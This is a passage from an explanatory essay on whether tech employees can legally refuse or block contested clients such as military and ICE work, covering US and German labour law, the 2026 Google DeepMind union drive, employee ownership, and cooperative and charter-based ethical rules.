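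Even if most employees choose a union, the company has to bargain with it only over pay, hours and other terms of employment. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurrence that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as how to invest the company's money.

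The Court came closer to client selection in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home in a dispute over its fee, and about 35 workers lost their jobs. Their union wanted to negotiate over the decision. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but not over the decision to drop the client. It also listed the choice of products among the decisions that affect employment only indirectly. If a union can't insist on bargaining over the loss of a client when its members lose their jobs, it is very unlikely to be able to insist when they object to a new client on moral grounds.

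An individual opt-out is a more promising demand, because it concerns which tasks an employer may assign and whom it may discipline. A union could probably require Google to negotiate over it in good faith, though Google would not have to agree.

An employer may also choose to negotiate over clients, but a binding promise could violate another part of the Act, which generally bans agreements between unions and employers to stop doing business with someone else. For example, a clause requiring Google to refuse work for Palantir might be unlawful even if Google wanted to sign it. The Supreme Court has not made a general exception for political causes. In 1982 it ruled against dockworkers who had refused to unload Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan.

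American law gives religious objectors more help. Employers must accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business, and officials also count moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. In a related case in 1981, the Supreme Court awarded unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who had quit after his employer transferred him to a department making tank turrets. An engineer who is a religious pacifist might therefore win an opt-out, but one who merely opposes ICE's current policies probably would not.

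### What German employees would be able to stop

German law gives employees formal roles in running a company even if they own none of it. Suppose a German software company with 3,000 employees wants to sell targeting software to an army.

| Institution | Legal powers | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Works council, elected by staff | Decides jointly with the employer on listed matters, such as working hours and software that monitors staff; can refuse transfers on certain legal grounds | Cannot stop the contract, but may be able to stop a particular engineer's transfer to the project |
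| Economic committee, appointed by the works council | Receives information on finances, production and business plans | May hear of the contract early, unless telling it would endanger business secrets |
| Supervisory board, with employees in half the seats | Appoints the top managers; approves the types of deal that its rules list | Can refuse the contract if that type of deal needs its approval |
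| Labour courts | Protect some refusals on grounds of conscience | Can protect an engineer who stays off the project, but not end it |

The works council can't call a strike to gain powers that the law doesn't give it. An arbitration panel can settle its disagreements with the employer over working hours, but not over which clients to accept.

The supervisory board is more powerful. German companies with more than 500 employees generally reserve a third of its seats for employee representatives, and those with more than 2,000 reserve half. This company's board would have 12 members, six from each side. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, the shareholders' representatives can choose one. If the board tied twice over the contract, the chair would get a second vote and the contract would pass by seven to six. To block it, the six employee representatives, one of whom is a senior manager,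 would need to stay united and win over one shareholder representative.

Employee directors could still learn about the deal, question the managers and make a close decision uncomfortable. But a founder could overrule them in other ways. In a private limited company, the owners can give the managers direct orders. In a stock corporation, the managers can appeal a refusal to the shareholders, who can approve the deal with three-quarters of the votes cast.

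### The researchers who refused in 1989

In 1989, Germany's Federal Labour Court strengthened the individual right to refuse work. Doctors at a German subsidiary of the drug company Beecham had declined to research a nausea treatment that could help cancer patients. A company document had also mentioned the market for it in a nuclear war, and the doctors feared that armies would use it to keep soldiers with radiation sickness fighting, which might make such a war seem easier to wage. The company dismissed them, and the lower courts sided with the company.

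The Federal Labour Court overturned the decision and sent the case back. It held that employers must consider a serious conflict of conscience when they assign work. Judges should ask whether the employee sincerely feels bound to refuse, without deciding whether the employee is right about nuclear war. They should then consider whether the employee could have expected such work when taking the job, how urgently the employer needs that person, and whether the conflict is likely to recur.

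On that test, an engineer who joined a weapons manufacturer would have a poor case for refusing to build weapons. One who joined Google in 2019, when its principles ruled out weapons, would have a better case than someone who joined after it dropped the exclusion in 2025. But an employer with no other suitable work to offer may still be able to dismiss the objector lawfully. That could easily happen to an AI researcher whose whole job is to improve a general model like Gemini.

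### The Google DeepMind union

DeepMind's London employees are seeking a similar right through a union. Fortune (2026) reported that they want an individual right to refuse projects, an independent ethics body, and the return of Google's old commitment on weapons and surveillance. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*. A DeepMind employee says in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that the union also wants to discuss Google's military contracts and get assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

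In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite gave Google ten working days to recognise them voluntarily. DeepMind's leaders refused in a letter on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the state conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The two sides then had 20 working days for talks, which they could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks fail, the unions can go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can order an employer to recognise them. The two unions had applied to it before, in a case involving Google UK Limited listed in the committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025).

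The committee can also decide which employees the union would represent, which may affect the result of a ballot. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes a dispute over this at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The union and the employer could not agree on how to treat managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October.

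DeepMind had still not recognised the unions at the start of December, but its employees were due to vote soon. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the result would cover about 1,200 people and that the unions needed more votes for than against. The organisers hoped more than half of the staff would vote, which would give the union a stronger claim to speak for them than the earlier vote among its own members. Steinhorn's account relies on two anonymous union supporters and Sofia Liguori, and its publisher, The Worker Agency, is sympathetic to labour campaigns.

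Google has agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. The agreement followed a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). It lets Prospect meet staff but gives it no right to negotiate for them.

### What recognition would oblige Google to discuss

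Winning the ballot would not force Google to negotiate over its Pentagon agreement. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that Google used almost the same words when it declined to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". The union supporters told Steinhorn that DeepMind now argues that it need not discuss which contracts and technologies its staff work on, and DeepMind is largely right about what the law can compel.

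The union could try to win more by threatening to strike. British law mainly protects strikes over matters such as terms of employment, the allocation of work and discipline. A strike for a contractual right to refuse weapons projects would fit those categories much better than a strike to make Google stop working for the Pentagon.

British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it says in writing that it is, but terms that become part of an employee's own contract are enforceable. An engineer could therefore go to court to enforce a contractual right to refuse a project, whereas a promise to create an ethics body might depend on Google's goodwill.

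DeepMind's researchers have more leverage than most union members. The union supporters said the company had made no layoffs for years and that it worried about losing people who are hard to replace. Liguori argued that AI companies can't withstand strikes because their models need continuous maintenance. But the London staff would be negotiating with one part of Google over contracts that executives in California approve. Their best chance is probably the individual right to refuse work on a project, which Google could grant without giving up a customer.

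### Owning shares without choosing clients

Employees who own shares in their company often have no right to decide which clients it accepts. Many American firms use an employee stock ownership plan, in which a trust holds shares for the staff. In a private company, the trustee usually votes those shares in board elections, while employees vote directly only on major events such as a merger. The board appoints the executives, who choose the clients.

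Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, says that its employees own it. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has about 1% of the shares, and a trade union committee holds the rest. Balding and Clarke (2019) argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* that the employees have only a contractual right to share in profits, which gives them no control over the company. Ren can also veto certain important decisions despite his small stake.

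Employee-owners may also like the work that outsiders object to. The physicist Robert Beyster founded Science Applications International Corporation, an American technology firm, in 1969, and its employees owned most of it until it sold shares to the public in 2006. Much of its income came from defence and intelligence agencies. Its staff had chosen to work for a defence contractor and profited when it grew, so there was little reason to expect them to reject Pentagon contracts.

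### Cooperatives and written rules

A worker cooperative gives each member one vote regardless of how much money they have put in, so a founder in a cooperative with 20 members has 5% of the votes. Members may decide on clients themselves, as some small firms do, or elect managers to do it. Igalia, a Spanish software consultancy that works on web browsers, is owned by its workers and makes major decisions in an assembly. Employees and contractors who aren't members may have no vote, so a cooperative could still assign disputed work to people who had no part in accepting it.

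Some cooperatives largely decide in advance which clients they will accept. Design Action Collective, a worker-owned firm in Oakland, California, makes graphics and websites for progressive, non-profit and social-change organisations. This focus excludes ICE and weapons manufacturers without a debate about each enquiry. It also makes agreement easier, because people who want a wider range of clients are unlikely to join. A general cloud company could not adopt such a narrow rule without fundamentally changing its business.

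The Co-operative Bank in Britain, which is neither a technology company nor a worker cooperative, has a more detailed rule for refusing clients. In 1992, after consulting its customers, it adopted an ethical policy under which it denies banking services to certain businesses, including some arms exporters. In 2013, when investors were about to take control, it wrote a commitment to its values and ethics into its articles of association, the document that sets out how a company must be run.

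A technology company could do the same with a red line or a staff vote. British companies normally need three-quarters of the votes cast to change their articles, so a founder with 60% could not remove the rule without other shareholders' support. Under the usual rule in Delaware, where many American technology companies are registered, a simple majority can change the equivalent document once the board has proposed it. A founder with most of the votes, like Zuckerberg, could then repeal the rule with the board's agreement, even if every other shareholder objected.

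A founder who wanted to prevent that could give a staff trust one special share and require the trust's consent to any change in the rule. The share need not pay dividends or carry any other vote. If the articles also required the trust's consent to a sale of the business, employees would have more protection against a new owner than Azavea's staff had when their company changed hands. The founder would have to grant this power voluntarily, probably before a lucrative client made it expensive, but could not withdraw it alone afterwards.
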